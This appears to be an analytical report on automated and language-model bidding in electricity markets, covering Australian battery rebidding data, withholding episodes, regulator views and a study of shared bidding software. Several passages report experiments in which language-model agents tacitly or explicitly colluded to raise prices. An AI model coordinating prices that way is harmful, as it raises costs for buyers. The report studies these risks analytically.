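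Sellers can always sell to the grid at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and buyers can always buy from it at 20 cents, so both sides gain from trading with each other at any price in between. Each round, the model receives its role (buyer or seller), the grid prices, and its bids and earnings from the last ten rounds. Its task is to maximise its gain over future rounds.

Over 100 rounds, the price rose from about 14 cents to 18 and was still rising at the end. Lotfi and colleagues use 15 cents as the equilibrium price. They attribute the rise to sellers asking for slightly more each time because earlier increases succeeded, and to buyers accepting because even 19 cents is better than paying the grid 20. When a simple trial-and-error algorithm replaced the language model, the price settled at about 16.5 cents.

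The language models may have drifted from one equilibrium to another that favours sellers, without any collusion between them, although the result looks like rising market power. Supply and demand are equal in this market, so any price between 10 and 20 cents is an equilibrium, not just 15. If everyone bids 18 cents, for example, nobody gains by changing their bid alone, because a seller that asks for more loses its sale to the buyers and has to accept 10 cents from the grid, while a buyer that offers less has to pay 20.

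Buyers' behaviour also matters more here than in most wholesale auctions, where a power station's owner mainly has to worry about rival sellers.

Lotfi and colleagues raised both grid prices by 7 cents and had language models, trial-and-error programs and random bidders compete without further training. The language models did about as well as before, but the trial-and-error programs kept making bids suited to the old prices and did worse than the random bidders. If this holds in wholesale markets, the need for a million rounds of learning would offer little protection against language models.

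Experiments outside electricity give more direct evidence of coordination. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), language models set prices for competing firms and quickly reached prices above the competitive level, partly to avoid starting a price war. The results extended to auctions. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), five sellers and five buyers traded for 30 rounds, and the sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Sellers using Claude 3.7 Sonnet compromised with buyers more readily than those using GPT-4.1. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* reports that language models coordinated without communicating in small repeated auctions, but competed again as the number of bidders grew.

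These models are well behind the best ones now available, and none of the experiments includes a power grid or hedge contracts. Results from one model may not apply to the next, but the owner's instructions are likely to matter whichever model is used. Fish and colleagues found that seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the instructions substantially changed prices. Li, Kim and Chen (2026), in *Behavioral Generative Agents for Power Dispatch and Auction*, saw a similar effect when language models bid on behalf of data centres for the right to draw power from the grid. When told to maximise profit in the next round, the model bid much like a standard formula for short-term profit, but it bid more aggressively in the early rounds when told to aim for the best final result.

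## How far bidding software is used in Australia, California and Europe

The simulated programs learned from the profits their bids earned, so the results carry over to real markets only if commercial software does something similar. The most detailed public information comes from Australia, where the AER asked companies about automated bidding (AER 2026), and software providers and battery owners replied in writing. The providers explained how their products work, but they were also arguing against new obligations.

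The AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) defines auto-bidding broadly, as the use of an algorithm with pre-set rules to determine at least one part of a bid, such as its price, quantity or timing, with little or no human involvement. A program that only updates a plant's available capacity would count, even if a trader chose every price.

### From forecast to bid

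A battery's bidding software first collects recent prices, the market operator's forecasts of price and demand, weather data, and readings from the battery, including its state of charge. Fluence's Mosaic product uses machine learning to forecast prices, according to the company's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026).

The program then applies the owner's limits. Tesla (2026), which sells Autobidder, lists price thresholds, limits on the state of charge and priorities among the battery's uses. The battery's warranty may restrict how often it can charge and discharge, and some owners have contracts to reserve energy for grid emergencies.

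Within these limits, the program searches for the most profitable plan across the energy auction and the reserve markets. Suppose a battery has 100 megawatt-hours left and can sell it all in one hour. The forecast price per megawatt-hour is $150 at five o'clock, $250 at six and $400 at seven, and the reserve market pays $20 an hour for each of the battery's 100 MW. The best plan is to stand in reserve at five and six and sell everything at seven, which earns $44,000. Selling at five would leave nothing to hold in reserve, so it would earn more only at a price above $440. The program therefore puts the battery's capacity for five o'clock in a price band above $440.

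At half past five, a new forecast shows more wind, and the expected price at seven drops to $200. Selling at six would now earn $25,000, and waiting until seven would earn $22,000. The program rebids, moving the six o'clock capacity into a low price band so that the operator accepts it. Modo Energy (2025), which analyses battery markets, found that most Australian batteries make late rebids of this kind.

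Each bid also includes how much the battery can deliver. Energy sold at six o'clock is not available at seven, so one change of plan affects this figure for many later intervals. Every five minutes, Mosaic can update the figures for the rest of the operator's schedule.

### Whether deployed software learns

Fluence says Mosaic uses machine learning to predict the price and then an optimiser to calculate the bid, so by this description it is not a learning agent. Fluence also says that reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, would be impractical for batteries because it cannot reliably keep them within physical limits and warranty terms.

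This is a weak reason to expect that nobody will use it. A developer could let a learning agent choose the prices and have ordinary code block any bid that broke a limit. In the Danish simulation, the programs chose only how steeply each offer rose, so the design kept their bids within limits. Fluence's account describes what Mosaic does now and is weaker evidence of what its competitors might build.

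Tesla says that people set Autobidder's strategy and that the program cannot coordinate with others without explicit human input. Tesla does not say whether any part of the program adjusts to the profits from earlier bids. The Australian Energy Regulator describes most existing automation as rule-based, but it knows of "some level of complex AI utilisation" in current products and expects more software that learns over time.

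Battery owners may also know little about how bidding software makes decisions. SEC Energy's *Updates to the AER's Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026) asks the AER to clarify how much of their decision logic software providers should reveal. SEC Energy, which belongs to the state of Victoria, owns batteries and buys their output.

Even a program that only forecasts and optimises can hold back sales at the peak if it accounts for how those sales affect the price. Mosaic's settings include a "price elasticity assumption", which is presumably an estimate of that effect.

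Tacit collusion would be harder for such a program. Mosaic plans only as far ahead as the operator's schedule runs, so it would not account for a price war next week. But if traders change the settings after a price war, or developers keep whichever version of the program earned the most, the bidding adapts to past profits even though the program does not learn.

Before Australia's 2025 election, Declan Kelly of the electricity retailer Flow Power wrote in WattClarity's *Hot chips, algorithms and electricity markets* that programs which teach themselves to collude were probably some way off in a market as complicated as Australia's, but would come eventually. Lotfi and colleagues have since shown that a language model can bid in a simple electricity market without the long training that Q-learning needs.

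### Australia's 73 million rebids

AER's counts of bids in the NEM show how quickly bidding has changed.

| Bids (millions) | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial offers | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Rebids | 5.4 | 73 |
| Rebids by batteries | 2.6 | 49 |
| All bids in the energy market | 1.3 | 12 |
| All bids in reserve markets | about 5.5 | 68 |

New plants explain little of the increase. The number of registered generating units rose from 295 to 420. If each had kept submitting about 23,000 bids a year, the total would have reached only 9.7 million, but the average rose to 189,000 per unit, or almost two for every five-minute interval. Two reserve markets that opened in October 2023 also account for only a small part of the increase, according to the AER.

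Five-minute settlement had a clearer effect. Before October 2021, sellers received a half-hourly average of the five-minute prices, so they gained less from adjusting their bids to each five-minute price. Bids from coal, gas, hydro and other established technologies rose from 3.1 million in 2020 to 7.7 million in 2025, mostly around the time of the change. Bids from newer technologies, including batteries, wind and solar, rose from 3.7 million to 72 million.

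Batteries were the largest cause, and their rebids made up 64% of the total increase. The causes overlap, because five-minute settlement also encouraged companies to build batteries. In the energy market, batteries' share of bids rose from 29% in 2021 to 73% in 2025, while the combined number of bids from coal, gas and hydro fell.

These figures greatly overstate how often a new bid affects the price. The operator uses only the last rebid before each auction, and about 85% of all bids in 2025 were for reserve markets. SEC Energy thinks many battery rebids make no material difference to price or quantity. Modo Energy found that batteries that rebid more often did not capture more of the available revenue, and that accurate forecasts mattered more.

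The bids also carry no label showing whether software wrote them. The AER proposed adding the letters "AB" to the stated reason for each automated rebid. SEC Energy supported the proposal, while Fluence, Tesla and the battery owner Neoen opposed it. Neoen argues in *Updates to the AER's Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026) that many bids combine human and automated input, so a yes-or-no label would mislead. The AER later postponed the guideline update that included the proposal.

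The AER nonetheless attributes "the vast majority" of rebids by batteries and renewable plants to automation. Kelly goes further in WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms* and says that every large battery in the NEM uses some kind of bidding platform. Both can be true because a trader may use a platform to send a bid that contains only the trader's own prices.

### Static bids in California

California's battery owners also use commercial software. Wesoff's *Massive energy storage system from Tesla and PG&E will use Fluence AI* describes an early example, in which the utility PG&E used Fluence's platform to bid its 182.5 MW battery at Moss Landing. But many of the state's batteries may bid in a much simpler way.

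Gridmatic, a company that sells forecasting and battery trading services, studied 30 Californian batteries and published the results in June 2026. It found that many owners left the prices and quantities in their bids unchanged for long periods. *California batteries missing out on revenue due to suboptimal bidding strategies* (Bonner, 2026) reports that the 30 batteries would have earned about $98 million more if they had all performed as well as the best one Gridmatic operates.

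A battery with fixed bids can miss high prices because it never charges or because it sells too early. Suppose it always offers to buy below $20 and sell above $50. On an ordinary day it might charge at $0 and sell at a little over $50. On a day when the price never falls below $100 and peaks at $500, it does not charge at all. If it still has energy from the day before, it sells that energy as soon as it can and has nothing left when the price reaches $500. David Miller, who wrote the Gridmatic study, gave similar prices in an interview for *Set it and forget it* (Bonner, 2026) to show what static bidders miss.

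To compare batteries, Gridmatic calculated a benchmark for each by adding up the prices in a day's most expensive hours and subtracting those in its cheapest hours, using as many hours of each as the battery can run at full power. For a four-hour battery, prices of $60 in each of the top four hours and $20 in each of the bottom four give a benchmark of $160 per megawatt. The best performer, the 100 MW Caballero battery, earned 141% of its benchmark, which would be about $226 per megawatt in this example. A battery can exceed 100% by also trading in the real-time and reserve markets.

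The $98 million is a poor estimate of lost revenue. Gridmatic compared the other batteries with an exceptional one, so most were bound to fall short. Miller acknowledged that some batteries' locations would have made 141% hard to reach, and called the figure indicative. The calculation also assumes that prices would have stayed the same, but they would have fallen in the most expensive hours if all 30 batteries had sold more then. Gridmatic also has a commercial reason to make its rivals' bidding look poor.

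Batteries' monthly earnings ranged from less than $1 per kilowatt to more than $6, with a median of about $2. For a 100 MW battery, that is under $100,000 to over $600,000 a month. Gridmatic attributes most of this variation to bidding, but contracts could also matter, because owners paid mostly for being available have less reason to pursue every price spike.

If static bidding is as common as Gridmatic reports, the simulations are a poor description of many of these batteries. An owner who keeps the same bid for weeks cannot punish a rival for undercutting it, although predictable bids may help a larger seller calculate its gain from withholding supply. An owner with static bids may still use software, since a program can submit the same prices every day.

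### Europe's less visible algorithms

Algorithm use is harder to measure in Europe. Orders in continuous intraday trading are anonymous, so outsiders cannot count those that come from batteries or software. Since 2024, the REMIT regulation has required companies that trade by algorithm to notify their national regulator and ACER, but the notices do not show how much of their trading the algorithms do.

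In Australia, bidding software prepares for the next auction, while in continuous trading it has to decide when to place, change or withdraw an order as other orders arrive. Software in continuous trading can also react to a rival's order immediately.

Many European battery owners hire an optimiser, a company that trades the battery for them. Depending on the contract, one optimiser can control several owners' batteries more directly than if it only supplied software.

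### What owners and buyers may gain

Kelly argues that the main benefit of bidding software is more competition. Running a power station in the NEM once took a team of traders, which kept small owners out. Software replaces much of that team. Good bidding is worth a lot to an owner, because the average large battery earned about A$150,000 per megawatt in 2024, or A$15 million for a 100 MW battery. Fluence also argues that the software helps small owners enter the market. Neoen regards the software as essential, but warns that the market could suffer if too many plants relied on one provider without proper separation between customers.

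Faster rebidding can also lower prices. According to the AER's *Electricity prices above $5,000/MWh* (2025), forecasts for 3 February 2025 showed ten half-hour periods of very high prices in South Australia and Victoria. Companies moved about 900 MW to lower price bands, and only one such period occurred in each state. But RenewEconomy reported that on the same evening Neoen moved 80 MW at its Hornsdale battery from low to high prices, citing an "updated state of charge", and the battery set the price at 7:15 pm. Traders can make both kinds of rebid by hand, so these events do not show how much difference the software made.

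### When the software goes wrong

The clearest malfunction was in Western Australia, which has its own market outside the NEM. Sellers there may not ask for more than their reasonable cost. An error in the trading software of Synergy, a state-owned company, inflated the offers for its Kwinana battery for eight months from late 2023. Energy-Storage.news' *Synergy fined AU$1.2 million over Kwinana battery software error* reports the regulator's estimates that the error raised the cost of wholesale electricity by about A$9.5 million, while Synergy gained only A$850,000. According to RenewEconomy, the battery also charged at around $250 per megawatt-hour when cheaper power was available at other times of day. Synergy admitted the breach and corrected the error after discovering it. The regulator accepted that the overpricing was unintentional, so prices were too high for months without anyone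 planning it or any program learning to do it.

Other failures come from wrong forecasts rather than faulty code. *AEMO EGM Presentation at CIGRE* (Falcon, 2025) describes an unusually cold day in Perth that August. Falcon is an executive at AEMO, which operates the markets on both coasts. Rooftop solar output swung with the sunshine, so demand from the grid fell by 35% in under 45 minutes, then rose almost as much. Batteries that bid by algorithm were not fully charged before the evening peak, began selling early in response to the price, and ran flat when the operator needed them most. Wet coal and a gas pipeline at its limit made the shortage worse.

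Extreme prices are difficult even for software that works as designed. WattClarity's *With the benefit of hindsight* (2024) discusses the evening of 30 July 2024 in South Australia, when the price exceeded $1,000 in 32 five-minute intervals. A battery with two hours of storage can run at full power for only 24 intervals, so its software must choose which high-priced intervals to use without knowing how many there will be.

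On another evening, two South Australian batteries were charging while the price was at the cap of $20,300. One of them, Templers, was drawing 3.5 MW on average, at a cost of about $5,900 every five minutes. In Energy-Storage.news' *Decisions look obvious after the event*, the software provider Optigrid explains that this can result from an instruction or from the battery's technical needs. But often the software has offered to pay a very high price for energy so that the battery is charged before a later spike, and the spike comes early.

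A provider's error can also affect the grid. WattClarity's *AEMO incident report released, on Frequency Spike due to Self-Forecast Vendor glitch* describes how a fault at a forecasting provider made the grid's frequency jump on 19 August 2025. The provider's software did not write bids, but a fault in bidding software used by many plants could also change their output all at once.

### Who can override it

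Fluence's customers can change Mosaic's limits during the day or enter a bid's price and quantity by hand. *Mosaic Intelligent Bidding Software*, a Fluence sales brochure, adds that owners can pause the algorithm at any time. Intervening may also increase revenue. In *ESR Bidding and Market Design*, a presentation for Fluence, Cate showed 15% more revenue when an expert guided the software, though this figure comes from the software's provider.

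Fluence cites several days of very high prices in June 2025 as evidence that traders use these controls. On those days, many batteries rebid less often than usual and kept to unusually narrow price ranges. If Fluence is right, people were choosing the prices in the hours when market power was worth the most, so the bids from those hours are little evidence of what the software would have done alone.

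In normal operation, people mostly supervise the software's settings, because each unit can submit more than 500 bids a day, too many for anyone to check. The AER considers it riskier for software to send bids straight to the operator if the owner cannot verify or change them. It also suggested requiring owners to be able to suspend their software at any time. Neoen objected that it needs the software to manage plants across several regions and markets. An owner with no manual alternative could stop a faulty program only by taking the battery out of the market, possibly when the grid was short of power.

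## How batteries bid and what they have done to prices

A battery owner bids to buy energy for charging and offers to sell it when discharging, and either the bid or the offer can set the price. Australia is a good place to study how battery bidding affects competition, because its fleet of large batteries nearly tripled in 2025. The bids affect buyers in the same way whether a trader or a program wrote them.

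### A growing fleet and falling prices

At the start of 2021, the NEM had five large batteries with a combined capacity of 261 MW, and they earned most of their revenue by providing reserves. Capacity reached 2.2 gigawatts (GW) by the start of 2025 and 6.1 GW by the end, according to the AER. In 2025, batteries earned about 80% of their market revenue by trading energy.

Average prices fell in every region in 2025, mainly in the second half of the year, but they were still higher than in 2021 everywhere except Queensland. The AER attributes part of the fall to batteries, which added offers at moderate prices in the evening, and part to new wind and solar farms.

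Battery owners also began to accept thinner margins in their bids, as one would expect under competition. In early 2024, they bid below −$100 per megawatt-hour for 80% of the charging capacity they offered, meaning they wanted to be paid more than $100 to take each megawatt-hour. Two years later, that share had fallen to 46%. Owners also offered to sell most of their new capacity for less than $300 per megawatt-hour.

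Gas and hydro owners offered less capacity at low prices during the evening peak and moved it to higher price bands. Across the NEM, the capacity offered between $0 and $300 hardly changed from 2021 to 2025, while the capacity offered above $300 grew by 22%. The bid stack is therefore steep on evenings when the batteries run out, which is when withholding capacity is most profitable. But gas plants set lower prices in 2025 than in 2024 although gas cost about the same, so competition from batteries probably limited what they could charge.

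Prices fell further in 2026. The average for the June quarter was the lowest for that quarter since 2020, according to AEMO's *Renewables, batteries continue to reshape energy markets* (2026). Galloway's *Quarterly Energy Dynamics report*, a presentation of AEMO's data, compares it with the June quarter of 2025. Several of the 2025 figures below come from RenewEconomy's *Bad bidding behaviour*, which quotes AEMO's report for that quarter.

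| | April–June 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average NEM price per MWh | $140 | about $74 |
| Half-hourly regional prices above $5,000 | 66 | 3 |
| Intervals in which batteries set the price | 17% | 36% |
| Average battery output | about 160 MW | 476 MW |
| Gap between batteries' selling and buying prices | $342 | $51 |
| Batteries' net revenue from trading energy | A$121 million | A$53 million |

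Battery owners sold almost three times as much energy as a year earlier, but their revenue from selling it fell by 45%. A single company that controlled every battery would have had good reason to sell less. The comparison is imperfect because other conditions changed too. The weather was mild, home batteries reduced evening demand, wind farms produced more, and fewer coal units were out of service.

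Battery owners had done better in the March quarter. Their revenue more than doubled from a year earlier to A$96.9 million, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Australia’s battery storage fleet triples daily load-shifting*, although the average price fell by 12%. AEMO's *Quarterly Energy Dynamics Q1 2026* (2026) describes spells of very high prices in South Australia, which probably helped. But battery capacity had also more than doubled, so revenue per megawatt changed much less.

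By the September quarter, batteries were setting the price in every region more often than any other technology, at an average of less than $85, according to the AER's *Monitoring performance and analysing trends*. South Australia's average price was $76, down from $124 a year earlier. The cost of reserves across the NEM fell from A$73.4 million to A$5.1 million.

In its annual review, the AER found no sign of sustained market power across the NEM. The test in Australian law is whether market power is sustained, so a market can pass even if a company has substantial market power from time to time. The AER also concluded that market conditions did not fully explain how some companies with several plants had bid, and that some of that bidding may have been an exercise of market power.

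### The quarter when batteries set prices at $478

Much of the evidence against the batteries comes from the June quarter of 2025. When a battery's offer to sell set the price, the price averaged $478, up from $245 a year earlier, according to AEMO figures that RenewEconomy quotes. The $478 average was nearly three times the average price that gas plants set. On 26 June, batteries set the price in about 80% of the intervals above $10,000, and did so less often only when they ran low on energy. RenewEconomy blames market power for most of this.

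A few extreme intervals can dominate the average price set by batteries. If batteries set the price at $150 in 97 intervals and at $11,000 in three, the average is about $476. Batteries also sell mostly in the most expensive hours, so they would set higher prices than coal plants even if every owner bid competitively.

The A$478 price was not unusual for the time. Batteries set an average price of A$185 in the September quarter of 2025, according to PV Tech's *Australia's solar PV and storage sectors drive record Q3 2025 performance*. That was A$314 less than a year earlier, so the average in the September quarter of 2024 was about A$499. Such large swings suggest that scarcity matters a great deal, although the growing number of batteries must also have made it harder to charge high prices.

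AER's *Wholesale markets quarterly Q2 2025* (2025) attributes much of the quarter's high average price to three days, 11, 12 and 26 June. Without them, Victoria's average would have been $104 instead of $168. Coal outages were 28% higher than a year earlier, wind output was low during the price spikes, and limits on the lines between regions reduced imports. The AER also lists rebidding as a cause of the high prices.

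Batteries also accounted for a small part of the growth in very expensive offers. Compared with a year earlier, companies offered 1,053 MW more capacity above $5,000. Hydro plants contributed 550 MW of this, gas plants 278 MW and batteries 146 MW. A battery that set the price at $9,000 may even have lowered it, if the next offer in the stack came from a gas plant at $15,000.

RenewEconomy's best evidence is AEMO's view that the high prices did not reflect a shortage of supply. If enough capacity was available, the price depended on what owners asked for it. A small owner with two hours of stored energy could still have been right to ask $10,000 at six o'clock if it expected that price at seven. But the price at seven depends on what other sellers ask. If owners expect high prices because they expect their rivals to withhold, even a bid that only reflects opportunity cost spreads the effect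 of that market power to an earlier hour.

*Charge, Discharge, Dominate*, an opinion article in RenewEconomy, examines rebids that the AER linked to prices above $5,000. In the second half of 2024, battery rebids contributed to nearly as many of these high-priced intervals as any other technology's rebids did, although batteries made up less than 3% of the NEM's capacity. The article treats a price above $5,000 as a good sign of market power because it exceeds every plant's running cost. But scarcity and the opportunity cost of stored energy can also raise prices, so the count indicates how much batteries influence prices without showing whether their owners abused that influence.

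The article also describes a way to withhold supply that is particular to batteries. An owner can empty a battery just before supply becomes tight, then earn more from its other plants when the price jumps. The auction record would show that the battery sold everything it had. Suppose a battery holds 100 megawatt-hours, and selling them at seven o'clock would keep the price at $1,000 per megawatt-hour instead of $10,000. If the owner sells at six for $300 instead, it gives up $70,000 on the battery but gains $3.6 million if it also has 400 MW of unhedged gas generation at seven.

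### Batteries in larger portfolios

If owners use batteries to raise the price for their other plants, companies with other plants should bid their batteries differently from companies that own only batteries. The AER compared the two groups in New South Wales in 2025. It sorted five-minute intervals by the region's spare capacity and by residual demand, the demand left after wind and solar. It then calculated how much of each group's battery capacity was offered below the market price, and so was likely to run. It did not compare bids with costs because a battery's opportunity cost changes too quickly.

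In the tightest conditions, the standalone batteries offered 60% of their capacity below the market price, while the batteries in larger portfolios offered 35%. The gap was similar in Victoria but less clear in Queensland and South Australia.

The New South Wales sample contains only two standalone batteries and five in portfolios where batteries made up less than a quarter of capacity, so one owner's strategy or one piece of software could account for much of the 60%. The AER grouped intervals by market conditions alone, so differences in how much energy the batteries held, or how long they could run, may also explain part of the gap. A battery that can run for only one hour has to be more selective about when it discharges than one that can run for four.

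The AER also suggests that a company may hold a battery in reserve in case one of its other plants fails. Suppose the price is $500 per megawatt-hour now. There is a 1% chance that a coal unit will fail later in the evening and send the price to $20,000, and otherwise the price will fall to $200. The later price averages $398, so an owner that only wants to maximise its expected revenue sells now. But a company that owns the coal unit and has already sold its output would have to buy expensive replacement power if the unit failed. It may keep the battery charged as insurance, even though this costs it an average of $102 for each megawatt-hour it holds back.

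That explanation holds only if the company gives up expected revenue for security. If it wanted only the highest expected revenue and could not influence the price, it would value the stored energy at $398, as a standalone owner would. Companies that supply households at fixed prices often pay for such security, and the AER notes that the market may work better as a result.

The other possibility is economic withholding. In the tightest intervals, New South Wales coal plants priced only about 2% of their capacity well above cost, so they could benefit from a higher price. But a company would also want to insure those same plants.

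Data on the companies' hedge contracts would help to separate the explanations, because a higher price benefits only a portfolio with unhedged output. But the published comparison does not sort the five batteries by how much their owners had hedged. The weak result in South Australia counts against a simple market power explanation, because *Charge, Discharge, Dominate* reports that battery owners use their market power most there.

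### Two days in South Australia

Events on 21 and 22 June 2026 show that a bid's purpose may be hard to tell from the bid itself. AER's *Significant electricity prices April to June 2026* (2026) lists the companies' rebids and their stated reasons. Over the two days, South Australia's wind farms averaged 85 MW of output from 2,766 MW of capacity. The weather was cold, network limits reduced imports on the main line from Victoria, and a second line had to carry power out of the region.

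The price averaged $8,689 in the half-hour ending at 8 pm on 21 June and $4,323 in the next. The following morning, it averaged $12,713 in the half-hour ending at 7:30 and stayed at the cap, which was $20,300 at the time, throughout the next half-hour.

From about 7:35 pm on the first evening, owners began to withdraw battery capacity. Batteries had offered an average of 759 MW in the previous hour, but during the expensive intervals they offered between 119 MW and 572 MW. For the auction at 7:50 pm, the operator needed just 16 MW of high-priced capacity. Four companies had withdrawn cheaper capacity beforehand:

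| Company and site | Capacity withdrawn | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| AGL, Torrens Island | 50 MW | Change in capability |
| Vena Energy, Tailem Bend 2 | 35 MW | Change in forecast price |
| Iberdrola, Lake Bonney | 22 MW | Change in forecast price |
| Neoen, Blyth | 54 MW | State of charge |

Each withdrawal was larger than 16 MW. If any one of the companies had kept its capacity in the market and been able to deliver it, the operator would probably not have needed the expensive offers, with all else unchanged. Engie also raised its offer price for 44 MW at its Dry Creek gas plant from $8,809 to $20,300, citing a new price forecast.

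The reasons these companies gave do not show whether they were trying to raise the price. A change in the forecast is a sensible reason to save energy for later, but an owner trying to push the price up could truthfully give the same reason. An investigator can check a low state of charge against the battery's records, but the records do not show whether the owner ran the battery down by choice or by misjudging the evening.

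Five minutes later, Neoen withdrew all 134 MW of low-priced capacity at Blyth, saying that the battery held less energy than forecast. Its other battery, Hornsdale, set the price. Hornsdale was close to its lower energy limit, so Neoen was cutting its output too and had little left to sell there at the higher price. Without that detail, the sequence looks like a company withholding at one site to earn more at another.

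Zen Energy withdrew 111 MW at its Templers battery on the first evening and again the next morning, both times citing an "availability adjustment" in response to the five-minute price. The identical quantity and nearly identical wording suggest a routine, perhaps an automated one, but the AER does not say who or what wrote the bids.

The batteries had few chances to recharge overnight because there was so little wind. Their combined offers fell from 326 MW to 1 MW as the price rose towards the cap on the morning of 22 June, and to zero shortly after 8 am. The prices at the cap therefore came mostly from a lack of battery energy. Gas plants may have added to them earlier that morning. At 6:18 am, AGL moved 155 MW at two gas sites to higher prices, citing changes in AEMO's forecasts. This contributed to high prices from 7:05 to 7:15, when AEMO needed between 30 MW and 90 MW of expensive capacity.

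Some owners may have emptied their batteries on purpose, as *Charge, Discharge, Dominate* describes, but ordinary forecasting errors would also lead batteries to sell early and run out. AEMO's forecasts had not shown the evening's high prices, and they showed the morning's only about an hour ahead. That makes a deliberate plan less likely, because an owner would have had to predict the spikes better than the operator did.

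The two days had a modest effect on wider prices. They raised South Australia's average price for the quarter by $13, to $95, but had no material effect on contract prices for the next quarter, so a company hoping to sell its next contracts at higher prices would have gained little. By contrast, according to the AER, three days of high prices in June 2025 helped push up contract prices for the following quarter by 4% to 21% outside Queensland.

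### A price spike caused by half a megawatt

Batteries can also drop out of a market even when their owners have offered their capacity at low prices. On 20 April 2026, maintenance on a power line meant that Queensland had to provide its own reserves, including 180 MW of a service that lowers the grid's frequency within one second if it rises too far. Neoen had offered 122 MW of this service at a low price from its Western Downs battery, and Akaysha Energy had offered 112 MW from its Brendale battery.

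Each battery could provide the service only while its energy output was below a set limit. At 5:30 pm, Western Downs was due to produce 255.57 MW against a limit of 255 MW, and Brendale 205.22 MW against a limit of 205 MW. These small excesses ruled out all 234 MW of cheap reserves, so the operator had to take 23 MW of expensive capacity instead. Over the previous two and a half hours, AGL had moved a net 23 MW at its Wandoan battery to $15,800, citing changes in what the battery could do, and that offer set the price.

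The price stayed below $2 in the rest of the half-hour. The AER calculates that the spike accounted for $237,000 of the cost of the service. The bids show that two rivals had offered their capacity cheaply. An investigator who looked only at accepted quantities would see both leave the market in the same five minutes while a third charged $15,800 for exactly the missing amount.

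## A test of whether rivals that share bidding software stop competing

Two batteries with different owners count as competitors in Australia's National Electricity Market, even if Tesla's software writes the bids for both. Eschenbaum's study, which appeared in July 2026 and was revised in August, tests whether such batteries bid like competitors. Its model of shared forecasts, described earlier, predicts that their bids will rise and fall together even if the software serves each owner separately. The main question is whether the software also holds back one owner's battery to protect another owner's profits.

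Eschenbaum concludes that rivals sharing bidding software do stop competing where one provider bids on behalf of a large share of the batteries, and that this costs buyers about A$5.5 million a year. The data are fairly strong evidence that these batteries pass up sales that look profitable for their owners, but weaker evidence that shared software is the reason.

### Who uses which software

AEMO does not record who writes a battery's bids, so Eschenbaum used public sources to match batteries to bidding providers. Fluence lists contracts in its investor filings, some owners have named their provider, and Tesla batteries usually come with Autobidder. The data cover 52 batteries at five-minute intervals from April 2025 to February 2026. Eschenbaum linked 42 of them to 11 providers, including companies such as AGL that run their own software. Autobidder bids for 14 batteries with a combined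 2.32 GW, and Fluence's Mosaic for 10 with 2.19 GW. Together they account for about two-thirds of the linked capacity.

| Region | Linked batteries | Providers | Largest provider's share of linked capacity | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 11 | 5 | Fluence, 63% | 4,620 |
| Queensland | 10 | 4 | Tesla, 59% | 4,180 |
| Victoria | 12 | 5 | Tesla, 57% | 4,140 |
| South Australia | 9 | 7 | AGL, 29% | 2,010 |

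The last column is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the providers' percentage shares. The index would be 2,500 with four equal providers and 10,000 with only one. In Queensland and Victoria, the index for providers is more than twice the index for owners, so the fleet would look much more competitive to a regulator that considered only ownership.

The links to Fluence are firmer than those to Tesla. Direct evidence supports all but one of Fluence's, while Eschenbaum rates seven of Tesla's 14 as only probable, typically because they are inferred from the owner's purchase of Tesla hardware. A wrong link would usually hide a real pattern rather than create a false one. But batteries with the same hardware may have similar warranty terms, which could make their bids alike regardless of the software used. Public sources also don't show whether an owner changed software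 provider during the period.

### Bids that move together

For each pair of batteries, Eschenbaum measured how closely their bidding was correlated over each day's 288 auctions, both in how high in the ten price bands they offered their energy and in when they rebid. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two batteries' bidding moved in step, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it was unrelated.

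The test compares the periods before and after 1 July 2025, when a disclosure reform took effect. AEMO began to publish how much energy each region's batteries held and, with a one-day delay, how much each individual battery held. Until then, traders had to infer rivals' stored energy from past output.

| Pair of batteries | Offer level, before | Offer level, after | Rebid timing, before | Rebid timing, after |
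|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same software, same region | 0.369 | 0.371 | 0.216 | 0.354 |
| Same software, different regions | 0.221 | 0.178 | 0.196 | 0.252 |
| Different software, same region | 0.271 | 0.226 | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Different software, different regions | 0.217 | 0.180 | 0.050 | 0.035 |

The software's influence is clearest in the timing of bid updates. After the reform, the correlation in timing between batteries in different regions was 0.252 if they shared software and 0.035 if they did not. Their owners usually have little to gain from coordinating, because each region has its own price. More likely, the software updates all its customers' bids on the same schedule or when the same new forecast arrives.

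The evidence on offer levels is weaker. Offer levels for pairs of batteries with the same software in the same region were no more alike after the reform than before, but those in the other three groups became less alike. The gap between same-software pairs in the same region and those in different regions therefore widened by 0.045. The period before the reform lasted only three months, April to June. Comparing the groups over the same days removes seasonal changes that affect all of them equally, but not changes that affect one region or one provider's customers.

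The new data also tied high offers more closely to scarcity. Eschenbaum measured the difference between what owners asked in their higher price bands when a region's batteries were unusually empty and when they were unusually full. In the early evening peak, that difference grew by about $1,100 per megawatt-hour after the reform. It did not clearly change later in the evening.

This can benefit buyers, because an owner who knows that other batteries are running low has reason to save energy for the hour when the grid will need it most. Owners' bids also came closer to the ones that would have earned them the most. Eschenbaum tested small changes to the energy bids in a random sample of intervals. At least one change would have earned the owner over $1 more in 21.7% of intervals before the reform, compared with 8.8% after it.

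Correlated bids don't show that owners stopped competing, since a shared forecast alone would make their bids move together. The gap in correlation between same-software and different-software pairs of batteries was larger in regions where fewer providers controlled the fleet. For higher-priced offers, the gap was about 0.16 larger for every additional 1,000 points on the concentration index. This fits the model, but there are only four regions, and they differ in many other ways.

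### How the conduct test works

To distinguish the effects of a shared forecast from those of a shared interest, Eschenbaum looked for sales that a battery did not make even though they would have benefited its owner. Researchers applied a similar profit test to traders in Alberta and England, but Eschenbaum also calculated how much each missed sale would have cost rivals using the same software.

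The calculation uses an estimate of what stored energy is worth, obtained by working backwards from the end of the evening. Suppose energy left in the battery at 10 pm is worth $70 per megawatt-hour overnight, and the price in the last auction before then is equally likely to be $50 or $150. The owner would sell at $150 and keep the energy at $50, so before that auction the energy is worth $110, the average of $150 and $70. In the previous auction, the owner would therefore sell only if the price were above $110.

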